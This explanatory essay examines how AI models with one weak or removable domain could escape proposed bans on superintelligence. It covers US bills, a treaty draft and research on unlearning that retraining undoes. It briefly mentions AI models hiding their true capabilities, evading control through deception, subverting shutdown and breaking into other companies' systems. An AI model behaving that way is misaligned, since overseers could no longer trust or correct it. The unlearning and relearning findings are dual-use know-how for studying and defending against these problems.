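# Weaknesses kept or easily removed to escape a ban on AI that surpasses humans in all domains

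## How one weak domain can take a model outside a ban

A ban on superintelligence is a proposed law or treaty that would forbid anyone to build artificial intelligence (AI) that is better than people at all, or nearly all, intellectual work. The best-known call for one is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. Its early backers included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It now has more than 71,000 signatures. By September 2026, bills in the United States and the United Kingdom had the same aim, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

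The one-sentence call is for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. It does not define superintelligence. The closest thing to a definition is in a paragraph of context above it, where the Future of Life Institute describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

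Other papers define superintelligence in much the same way. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all domains), defines superintelligence as AI that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but its draft treaty limits the computing power used in training, not the abilities of the finished model.

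An all-domains ban prohibits only AI that surpasses humans in all domains. Read literally, it allows a model that surpasses humans in every domain but one. The Institute wrote its sentence for signatories, not courts, so it would be unfair to hold it to the standard of a statute. But a law that copied the sentence would have the same gap.

### Why one shortfall is enough

Suppose a statute lists *n* domains of cognition. For each domain *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the model's score and *h*ᵢ the best human's score. The ban applies only if *s*ᵢ is greater than *h*ᵢ in every domain, which means the smallest of the differences *s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ must be above zero. A model that fails to beat the best human in even one domain is therefore outside the ban, however much it improves in the others.

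One weak domain matters because the abilities of AI models don't rise and fall together, as people's largely do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes AI abilities as "jagged": the same model does very well on hard benchmarks and fails at some basic tasks. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) draws on the psychology of human testing, where an extreme deficit in one broad ability usually brings serious impairment overall. A test that requires every ability at once is therefore more reasonable for a person than for an AI model.

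Hendrycks and colleagues measured this unevenness by dividing cognition into ten domains, following the theory behind most modern intelligence tests. Each domain is worth ten points, so 100 represents a highly proficient, well-educated adult. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored ten in mathematics, ten in reading and writing, and zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from one occasion to the next. Its total across all ten domains was 57.

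The same authors warn about a system that scores 90 overall and zero on memory. A stronger version of that system will serve as an example from here on. Call it the forgetful model. It beats every living expert in nine domains, and each morning it has lost whatever anyone told it the day before. An all-domains ban does not apply to it. A ban that worked by adding up the scores and set the line at, say, 85 would apply, so the gap comes from the demand for every domain and not from testing as such. (Hendrycks and colleagues distrust the sum for their own reasons, since a high total can hide a crippling failure, and they recommend publishing the full profile.)

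Changing "all" to "nearly all" helps a little. If "nearly all" means nine domains out of ten, the forgetful model is now illegal, but a model with two weak domains is legal. A statute that tolerates *k* weak domains still permits every model with *k* + 1. The extra weaknesses are not always hard to come by, because the count depends on how the drafters divide abilities into domains. Hendrycks and colleagues split memory storage into three narrower abilities (linking items, remembering the gist, remembering word for word), and GPT-5 scored zero on each. One missing mechanism therefore counts as one failure on a list of ten domains and three on a finer list. They also point out that abilities depend on each other. Understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory together, so a model that couldn't hear would also score lower in domains other than hearing.

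In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems already amount to general intelligence against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. Under the others, it either failed or could not be decided. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and offers it as a demonstration, not a validated result. Still, it is hard to dispute the implication that whoever sets the definition can bring regulation forward or delay it.

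There is a respectable argument that a model with one weak domain may be much less dangerous than superintelligence, but it has two problems. The argument is that superintelligence is dangerous because it is good at everything, and a single weakness can limit the whole model. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and a model without memory would struggle with any project lasting weeks. However, they also list kinds of AI that don't need every domain and could arrive before general intelligence, including systems able to engineer pandemic pathogens or run cyber campaigns against power grids. The argument also assumes that the weakness remains, and many weaknesses in AI models are later fixed.

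### Fine-tuning, tools and scaffolds

Developers first build a large model through pre-training, a long and expensive stage that adjusts billions of numerical weights to fit a very large body of data. They then have three common ways to make the model better at something without repeating that stage.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of fine-tuning a system to use a web browser. The gains can be large. According to Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, the makers of OLMoE Instruct, an openly released model, raised its average score on their evaluations from 35 to 48 while leaving most of pre-training unchanged.

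A tool is a separate program that the model can operate, such as a search engine or a calculator. Adding one doesn't change the model's weights. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, could run code it wrote in an isolated environment while it played unfamiliar games whose rules it had to work out.

A scaffold, which benchmark testers call a harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, retries or a way to divide up a task. On those games, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, and the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning from one call to the next, as Buntz reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026). OpenAI's adapter was specific to its own models, so the size of the jump may not carry over to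 others.

Epoch AI's summary of the study by Davidson and colleagues gives a rough idea of what this kind of work costs. A typical enhancement improved benchmark results by as much as pre-training with 5 to 30 times the computing power would have. The one-time cost of the enhancement was below 10% of the cost of pre-training in every case, and often below 0.1%. Some enhancements were cheap to set up but raised the cost of each use by up to about 100 times. The figures date from 2023 and from weaker models, so they are a better guide to the order of magnitude than to exact costs.

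### Demonstrated, elicited and reachable capability

A ban on models that "can" outperform people needs to say what "can" means. There are at least three candidates.

Demonstrated capability is what a model has done in tests in its current form. If a tester tells the forgetful model a story on Monday, then opens a new session on Tuesday and asks for the ending, the model can't give it, so it has no demonstrated capability in memory.

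Elicited capability is what the model can do after evaluators have tried to bring out its best through prompting, tools or light training. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, recommends that evaluators find the most important causes of failure and then patch them, train the model further or improve the scaffold. They might give the forgetful model a file and instruct it to write notes there at the end of each session and read them at the start of the next, which lets it retell the story on Tuesday.

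Reachable capability is what the model could do after any modification within a stated effort limit, including modifications nobody has tried. The effort limit is the most money, compute, time, data and skill that a modification may take and still count as modest. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might one day come from a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights based on experience. If a competent team could fit such a module to the forgetful model within the limit, human-level memory is within its reachable capability, even though no evaluator has seen it remember anything unaided.

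The capability that evaluators elicit is imperfect evidence of the capability a model could reach. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could carry out its procedure within a month. It warns that evaluators may underestimate a model when an easily fixed limitation never shows up as a specific failure, and overestimate it when they dismiss a real failure. Partly for this reason, METR (2024) suggests adding a safety margin for what further modest work could unlock, including work by outsiders who have stolen the weights.

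This definition depends mostly on its effort limit. Without one, every ability is reachable from every model, since a rich enough developer could always train a new model from scratch. If the limit is zero, reachable capability is the same as demonstrated capability. The concept's usefulness to a legislator depends on where the limit falls between those extremes, and the summary of the American bill quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* specifies it only with the word "easily".

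Hendrycks and colleagues would not accept the notes file as memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that feeding a model ever longer records is expensive and breaks down on work that spans days or weeks. This objection is sound if the question is whether the model has a certain mental faculty, but it has less force against the Future of Life Institute's wording, which concerns performance on tasks. If the forgetful model does the task better than any human by using its notes file, it has still outperformed humans.

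### Deliberate or accidental, cheap or costly

Weaknesses differ in how they came about and in how hard they are to remove. The two differences are independent, so there are four kinds of weakness.

| | Cheap to remove | Costly to remove |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | A developer skips the short round of training that would teach its model to use spreadsheets. | A developer strips every text on biology out of the data before pre-training begins. |
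| **Accidental** | A model fumbles an unfamiliar booking website until someone gives it a page of instructions. | A model cannot keep what it learned last week, and its makers know of no good remedy. |

The placings are debatable. If a small amount of biology text were enough to restore the missing field, that example would move to the left. Long-term memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues counted among the significant barriers in 2025, would also move left if someone found an easy fix. A weakness can change columns because techniques improve, even if the model stays the same.

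A weakness can also move from one row to another. A retained weakness is one that the developer chose to create or chose not to repair. The trouble with the booking website began as an accident, but it becomes a retained weakness if the developer notices it, works out that a repair would bring the model under the ban, and leaves it alone. This would be hard to prove, because developers often leave things unrepaired to save money or meet deadlines, and the only evidence that they were evading the ban may be in somebody's email.

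A removable weakness is a deficit, deliberate or not, that a modification within the effort limit would remove. Whoever obtains the booking-website model can correct its accidental flaw as easily as a planned one, and the corrected model is just as capable. An anti-circumvention clause, a rule that punishes arranging matters to avoid a prohibition, depends on the developer's intent (the rows of the table), so it would miss accidental weaknesses that are easy to remove. A rule that counts reachable capability depends instead on how much effort the correction takes (the columns). It would not apply to the developer who stripped out biology, whatever the motive, as long as the field stayed hard to restore.

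A safeguard, unlike a weakness, blocks the use of an ability the model still has, through a refusal, filter or access rule. OpenAI first tested Astra's hacking skills without the safeguards of the commercial product. On one benchmark, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for the company's previous leading model in that field. Evaluators who tested a version that refuses to write such attacks would record a weakness the model does not have. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their safeguards are easier to remove and that developers cannot recall the models after release.

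### No ban yet to escape

There is no well-known case of a developer keeping a weakness to escape an AI ban, which is unsurprising because no such ban appears to be in force anywhere. The American bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went to committee after their introduction in September 2026, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes them as unlikely to pass Congress. The claim that developers would exploit this loophole is a prediction based on their incentives.

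Some of those incentives discourage developers from keeping a weakness, because a less capable model loses them customers. A model without memory, for example, has to learn its context afresh in every interaction, which makes it less useful, and researchers at many companies are working to remove limitations of this kind. A developer is unlikely to seriously weaken its best product just to fall outside a ban's definition if the damage would be real and permanent.

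A developer would prefer a weakness that counts under the statute but that customers either don't notice or can fix themselves with a little fine-tuning or a better scaffold. Keeping such a removable weakness would do the developer almost no harm, while the American bill punishes some violations with up to 20 years in prison. A company's lawyers would therefore at least ask which domain the model could fail with the least harm to the business.

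## What laws, bills and treaty drafts say about capability a model could be given

A company looking for the easiest way to escape a ban would start with the ban's wording, and several American drafters have tried to anticipate this. Since 2023 they have defined the AI that worries them as systems that have certain abilities or could easily gain them, though none has defined "easily" in numbers. Other drafters, in Europe, in two American states and among campaigners for an international treaty, rely wholly or partly on the computing power used to develop a model, so a weakness in the finished model matters less.

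### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), created a category called "dual-use foundation model" for models whose developers might have to report to the federal government. It did not ban any AI. To belong to the category, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data), have at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be a model that "could be easily modified" to do so.

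The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception. A model had to perform well at only one. If it was excellent at hacking but useless at chemistry, it still belonged to the category, whereas that weakness could exempt it from a ban on AI that surpasses humans in all domains. The order also did not require comparing the model with human experts.

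Under Biden's executive order, a model met the definition "even if" its developer supplied it to users with technical safeguards against the unsafe abilities. A weakness did exclude a model, however, if nobody could easily remove it.

The order did not define "easily" or specify who would do the modifying. A developer has the weights, the training code and the staff who built the model, while someone who has downloaded an open-weight model may have only a rented computer and a weekend to work. A change that is easy for the developer can therefore be impossible for the downloader.

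The drafters also did not choose a unit for measuring ease. Suppose that pre-training cost $500 million and that a fine-tune restoring a missing skill costs $500,000. That is a thousandth of the pre-training cost but more than most individuals can afford. Or suppose the fine-tune costs $300 but needs a data set that only four laboratories hold. A court could call either fine-tune easy, or not easy, without contradicting the text.

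President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, so developers could tell whether they had to report without deciding what counted as an easy modification. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The phrase came back in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced as S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. Unlike the order, the bill defines "artificial superintelligence". The term means AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit," all of three characteristics:

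1. It can enable a device or software to work autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can enable a device or software to match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", including those that involve decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
3. It can give a device or software the potential to change or improve its own functions independently, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight" and pose substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

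The forgetful model, whose one weak domain is memory, probably has the second characteristic, which requires only "most" domains, although its developer could argue otherwise because the definition expressly mentions learning. But it lacks the first characteristic, because a model that loses everything overnight can't pursue a broad objective for weeks. AI must have all three characteristics to count, so the model falls outside the definition. The gap therefore remains, but it comes from the first characteristic rather than the list of domains.

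The words "can easily be modified to exhibit" in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill close much of this loophole. If giving a forgetful model a notes file is an easy modification, and the file lets it work for weeks, the model is superintelligence under the bill. The bill may cover this case even without that phrase, because each characteristic concerns what the AI can enable "a device or software" to do, and a scaffold is software. On that reading, the test already includes the notes file.

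The phrase has a second ambiguity besides "easily". Write *M* for the model, *m* for a modification, *c*(*m*) for the effort it takes and *E* for the effort limit. There are two ways to read the definition:

- There is a single modification *m*, with *c*(*m*) ≤ *E*, after which *M* has all three characteristics together.
- For each characteristic *i* there is some modification *m*ᵢ, with *c*(*m*ᵢ) ≤ *E*, after which *M* has characteristic *i*.

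Any model that meets the first test meets the second, but a model can meet the second and fail the first. Three repairs that are each easy may be hard to make together, and repairing one ability can damage another. The wording favours the first reading, because the AI must be easy to modify so that it exhibits "all" of the characteristics. This reading helps a developer whose model has several removable weaknesses, because the developer could argue that removing all of them is not easy, even if removing each one is.

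The bill does not prohibit superintelligence. Its definition of the term matters only to a testing program in the Department of Energy, which would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and would propose ways to prevent it, up to nationalization. Developers of "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, would have to join the program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A developer could avoid these duties by training with slightly less computing power, but not by keeping a weakness in the model.

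Under the bill, a person who "substantially modifies" an advanced system becomes a covered developer, with the same duties as the company that built it. An easy modification is unlikely to count as substantial. Someone could therefore add the last missing ability with a small fine-tune, turning a model into superintelligence as the bill defines it, without becoming answerable to the program.

The bill would require testers to use methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks (prompts or tricks that get a model past its safeguards) they expect in the real world. Such tests would expose abilities that a model has but refuses to use. The bill has no similar instruction to fine-tune a model and see what abilities it gains, though access to the weights would make that possible. It counts some forms of scheming as adverse incidents, including a system "hiding its true capabilities" from its designers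 or operators, but that provision would not apply to a developer who hid them from the government.

The bill-tracking site LegisTrack still listed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* as in committee in April 2026. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the 119th Congress ends in January 2027.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed a prohibition, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, and their description of it changed between those dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from the day of the announcement, used nearly the same formula as Hawley and Blumenthal. The release from the day of introduction, which the Orlando Advocate republished as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation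 to Create New Federal Agency*, did not.

| Text | Compared with humans | Across | Easy modification | Other ways to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Matches or exceeds | Most domains or tasks | Counts | None, and two more characteristics are necessary |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds | A broad range of domains or tasks | Counts | Ability to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity |
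| Sanders–Casar release, 23 September 2026 | Exceeds | Most domains | Not mentioned | Ability to destroy or disempower humanity |

The later description is narrower in three ways. It leaves out AI that only equals people, replaces "a broad range" with "most domains", and omits the clause about modification. The Los Angeles Times report from the day of introduction also omits that clause. The clause may still be in the bill, since press releases and news stories both leave out details. But if the sponsors removed it, the main prohibition would be much less likely to cover a model with a removable weakness than it was under the summary.

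Even the summary applied the phrase to only half of its definition. That half covered a system that matched people across a broad range of tasks or could easily gain the ability to do so. The other half covered only systems that already had "sufficient capabilities" to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A developer could argue that a model that needed only an easy fine-tune to gain this second ability was legal, as long as it didn't meet the first half of the definition.

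The bill also deals with weak domains by banning dangerous abilities one at a time. According to Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and internal deployment counts. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers.

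The sponsors' statements give an idea of the rest. A 3 September release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described a ban on systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". On the day the bill was introduced, Casar spoke of halting the capacity to develop biochemical weapons.

Banning precursors removes most of the benefit of keeping a weakness. The forgetful model could still be illegal because it can speed up AI research or hack. To escape the ban, its developer would have to weaken it on every listed characteristic, including abilities that customers pay for, such as skill at machine-learning research.

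However, the precursor rule seems to apply to what a system displays, and a model whose developer has trained away a listed ability no longer displays it. The phrase "could lead to" explains why an ability is on the list, and it would be a stretch to read it as covering a model that lacks the ability but could regain it.

This matters because the sponsors expect developers to remove abilities. One job of their proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would be to "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", including unauthorized cyberattacks. Suppose the department orders a company to remove its model's hacking skills, but a few hours of fine-tuning can bring them back. If the law counts abilities that are easy to restore, the company has not complied and breaks the law by releasing the model. If the law counts only the abilities the model displays, the company has complied. Anyone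 who downloads the weights could then restore the skills, and that person would be the one breaking the law.

The sponsors also propose to punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bill's pauses and prohibitions. Individuals would face prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains means dissolving and losing their charters. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that violators could forfeit intellectual property and other assets.

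Keeping a weakness in a model is not obviously circumvention. A company that builds a less capable model to stay legal has complied with the law, just as a driver who stays slightly under the speed limit has. The company is evading the law only if the missing ability could easily be added. An anti-circumvention clause therefore has to account for abilities a model could easily be given in order to distinguish evasion from compliance.

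A violation might be easier to prove under this law than under one that required intent. According to Tom's Guide, the criminal penalties extend to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside the companies, who violate the law recklessly. In criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. An executive who released a model after reading an internal memo warning that a week's work would restore a banned ability could be reckless without intending to evade the law. This applies only if the law covers abilities that are easy to restore, because otherwise the release wouldn't be a violation.

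The bill was still in committee in early November 2026, and it too will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Casar said on a podcast in November that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

### Does the bill ban today's models?

Schlangen argues that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw AI that leading developers already have. He cites the sponsors' own release, in which they assert that AI models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors, so he reasons that the bill bans these models if the sponsors are right about them.

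Schlangen quotes the press release accurately, and his inference about hacking looks strong. Sanders's office cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which AI broke into other companies' systems. If the hacking provision is as broad as Schlangen says, it would be hard to keep the models responsible outside its scope. A press release doesn't bind a court, but a defendant would struggle to argue that a model lacks an ability it has publicly used.

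The inference about research is weaker. Schlangen is right that, grammatically, "greatly" qualifies only "accelerate", so a system that automates needs no particular degree of success. But the system must automate or accelerate "the process of artificial intelligence research and development", and a model that writes code and runs experiments while people choose the questions has automated only parts of that process. A court could decide either way whether that is enough. The sponsors' release helps little, because "automate research" is ambiguous in the same way.

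The other half of the provision may be easier to satisfy. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. If so, the models would have improved less than one and a half times as fast as before without AI's contribution, which means AI would have raised the pace by at least a third. Schlangen accepts that it is debatable whether a third counts as "greatly". The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest kind to measure and probably the easiest to speed up.

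He complains more broadly that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is true, but the complaint doesn't distinguish a system that can already hack and has hurt nobody from one that could hack only after fine-tuning. The precursor list, as he describes it, concerns the first kind. His headline accuses the bill of criminalizing today's AI "for what tomorrow's AI might do", which fits the "easily modified" clause of the 3 September summary better than the provision he analyses.

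It is also unlikely that the sponsors covered current systems by accident. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he told reporters that targeting recursive self-improvement was critical to the bill. Schlangen has a stronger objection, which is that the bill uses the term only once and never defines it, though a developer could face 20 years in prison.

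If his criticism is sound, retained weaknesses matter more. A bill that outlawed every leading model would force companies to either shut the models down or remove the listed abilities, and most would presumably try to remove them. Many deliberately weakened models would then be in use, and the law would need a test for which weaknesses would last.

### Computing power instead of abilities

Any definition that describes an outcome leaves grey areas, and a company's lawyers will look for them. Sponsors can shrink those areas by naming the precursor abilities they want to prohibit, as Sanders and Casar do, or by setting numerical thresholds. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* mostly sets thresholds. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The draft says that its writers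 are not policymakers and that its numbers are best guesses.

The treaty defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The definition doesn't list domains, so a model that is weak in one still counts if it could destroy humanity anyway. No inspector can test for that, so if a developer trains AI without authorization and breaks the computing limits, the parties must assume that the developer was trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors then don't need to examine the model's abilities, and pointing to its weaknesses doesn't help the developer.

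The limits are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic a computer performs during training. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to a new international agency before starting them. Runs below 10²² are unrestricted. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, both count as training. Post-training means any run after a model's pre-training, and includes all further training of models that existed before the treaty. The rule on existing models matters for retained weaknesses because the most capable models on the day the treaty took effect would be ones that already existed.

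If the forgetful model were one of these, its makers could not legally repair its memory with a run above 10²³ FLOP, and they would have to report a run half that size. The agency could demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if it found worrying abilities. None of these rules would apply to a repair that took less than 10²² FLOP.

That much computing is not hard to get. The draft allows clusters with less capacity than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips to stay outside monitored facilities, and it prices sixteen at about $500,000 in 2025. At the chip's rated speed of 990 trillion operations a second, sixteen would perform 10²² operations in a little over seven days. Real training runs are less efficient, so a small company might need a few weeks. Article IV also caps each run separately and has no rule for adding up several small runs on the same model. The draft has a comparable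 clause for hardware, which forbids the parties to split up or reassign chips to keep a cluster below the monitoring threshold.

Tools and scaffolds are mostly outside these limits too. For its controls on research, the draft defines the methods used to create frontier models, and the definition excludes anything that does not change the model's parameters, giving prompting as an example. A notes file does not change them either. Article I forbids the parties to seek superintelligence "by any means" or to permit activities that materially advance toward it, and a government could use those words against a scaffold that made an old model much more dangerous. But the government would then have to argue about what the scaffold achieved, which the numerical limits were supposed to make unnecessary.

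This treaty is stricter than any of the bills in requiring an exemption to train a large model for a single purpose, such as driving a car or medicine. The exemption takes a two-thirds vote of the agency's Executive Council. The developer must show in advance that the model is narrow, and the agency would keep oversight of the work. The agency's staff can also propose new thresholds, and its Director-General can impose urgent changes for thirty days, so the agency could quickly restrict an easier way to repair weaknesses.

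### Europe, California and New York

Three sets of rules already on the books regulate large models without banning them, and each treats later changes differently.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above the threshold is still exempt if it can do only a narrow set of things. The Commission's examples are models for transcribing speech, playing chess or forecasting the weather. The forgetful model is much broader than these, and it would still meet the definition if it lacked one domain, or even three, because the definition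 requires only a wide range of tasks.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied all had one-time costs well below a third of the cost of pre-training, so if computing power is a fair proxy for cost, none of them would have made a company a provider. The Commission wrote the rule to spare small firms that adapt existing models, and a third is a sensible figure for that purpose. It would be far too high as an effort limit in a ban, since almost nobody would call a modification that large easy.

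California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by calling the last part of training a fine-tune. But the threshold doesn't depend on what the model can do. A short fine-tune that restores a missing ability adds almost nothing to the total, and tools and scaffolds add nothing.

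California's definition has no separate provision for distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A distilled copy can inherit much of the original's ability using a small fraction of the computing power. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, as well as any model distilled from one of these for more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June text is a better guide to drafting than to developers' current obligations. An "easily modified" clause could borrow two features of the June text, which ties a cheap copy to its expensive source and measures the effort in dollars. But $5 million would be an odd threshold, because it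 would exclude cheaper copies, and a ban on reachable capability would mainly target cheap modifications.

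## Experiments that leave an ability out of a model and then train it back

American drafters left "easily modified" undefined, but researchers have been measuring something close to it for a different reason. They want developers to be able to publish a model's weights without also publishing knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. So they make a model that lacks knowledge of a subject, then measure how much work it takes to add that knowledge.

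A developer could use the same techniques to try to stay outside a ban on AI that surpasses humans in all domains. The work needed to undo them would show whether the resulting weakness can be removed.

### Three ways to create a weakness

In filtering, the developer deletes documents about a subject before pre-training, so the model never learns from them. In unlearning, the developer trains the finished model to do badly on a subject while trying to preserve its other abilities. A developer can also omit a whole type of input. For example, a model built to take in only text can't process photographs, even if it was trained on text about photography.

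A company would have to repeat pre-training to apply filtering to a model that already exists. Unlearning is much cheaper, so the company would probably try it first if a new law banned that model.

To test how hard a weakness is to remove, researchers fine-tune the weakened model on the missing subject until it matches a model that never had the weakness. They measure the training this takes in steps (one step is one adjustment of the weights) or in tokens, the word fragments a model reads. They measure the ability with exam questions or with loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss is a rougher measure of ability, because a model can predict medical prose fairly well and still give bad medical advice.

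### What unlearning leaves behind

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test of whether unlearning erases knowledge or only hides it. They collected facts that don't help predict one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and used three unlearning methods to make Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion weights, do worse on questions about all of them. Then they retrained it on four-fifths of the facts (628 multiple-choice questions, with at most six passes through them) and tested it on the remaining 157. Learning the date of one event can't teach a model the date of another, so if it got the held-back questions right, the answers must have been in its weights all along.

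They divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back questions by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pre-training, the ratio was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Even when they pushed one method so far that accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 25%, about what guessing gives with four options, retraining still recovered most of the forgotten facts.

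Unlearning held up better in one experiment, in which Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on made-up birthdays and then made it unlearn them. The ratio stayed below 35% with two of the three methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning instills facts less deeply than pre-training does, and they warn that tests on freshly taught facts make unlearning look more durable than it is.

An attacker may not need to train a model on the forgotten subject to restore the ability. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, restored almost all of the lost performance by training on unrelated data. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless fine-tuning data tended to revive the forgotten content in a model that had been through unlearning, but ideally would not do so in a model retrained without that content. This is a problem for any rule that depends on intent, because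 a customer who fine-tunes a model on ordinary company documents could restore a missing ability by accident, when neither the customer nor the developer meant to break the law.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method closer to what an evading developer might want, since it makes a model forget everything outside one chosen domain. After further fine-tuning on just 400 general-purpose examples, about 40% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. That figure measures only harmful answers, so it doesn't show that the lost abilities came back in general. The researchers recommend the method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards, which rules out open-weight release.

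Some newer methods appear to resist retraining better. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), researchers made a model that handles images and text forget visual knowledge, then retrained it on 20% of the forgotten data. Its accuracy on questions about the forgotten material rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. However, the researchers were attacking their own method, and a more persistent attacker might do better. When Deeb and Roger tested a technique designed to resist fine-tuning, they recovered the hidden facts after searching widely for training settings that worked.

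### Removal that lasts

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, isolated the reason unlearned knowledge returns so readily, using two small models of 100 million weights each. They trained one on equal amounts of English and Korean, and the other on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until almost no difference remained. Judged by their outputs alone, neither model appeared to know any Korean.

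When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned far faster. They also trained a third model from random weights to copy the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. The formerly bilingual model's weights had retained Korean that didn't appear in its answers. In the terms used here, the models had the same demonstrated capability but different reachable capability, and testing their answers alone could not have told them apart.

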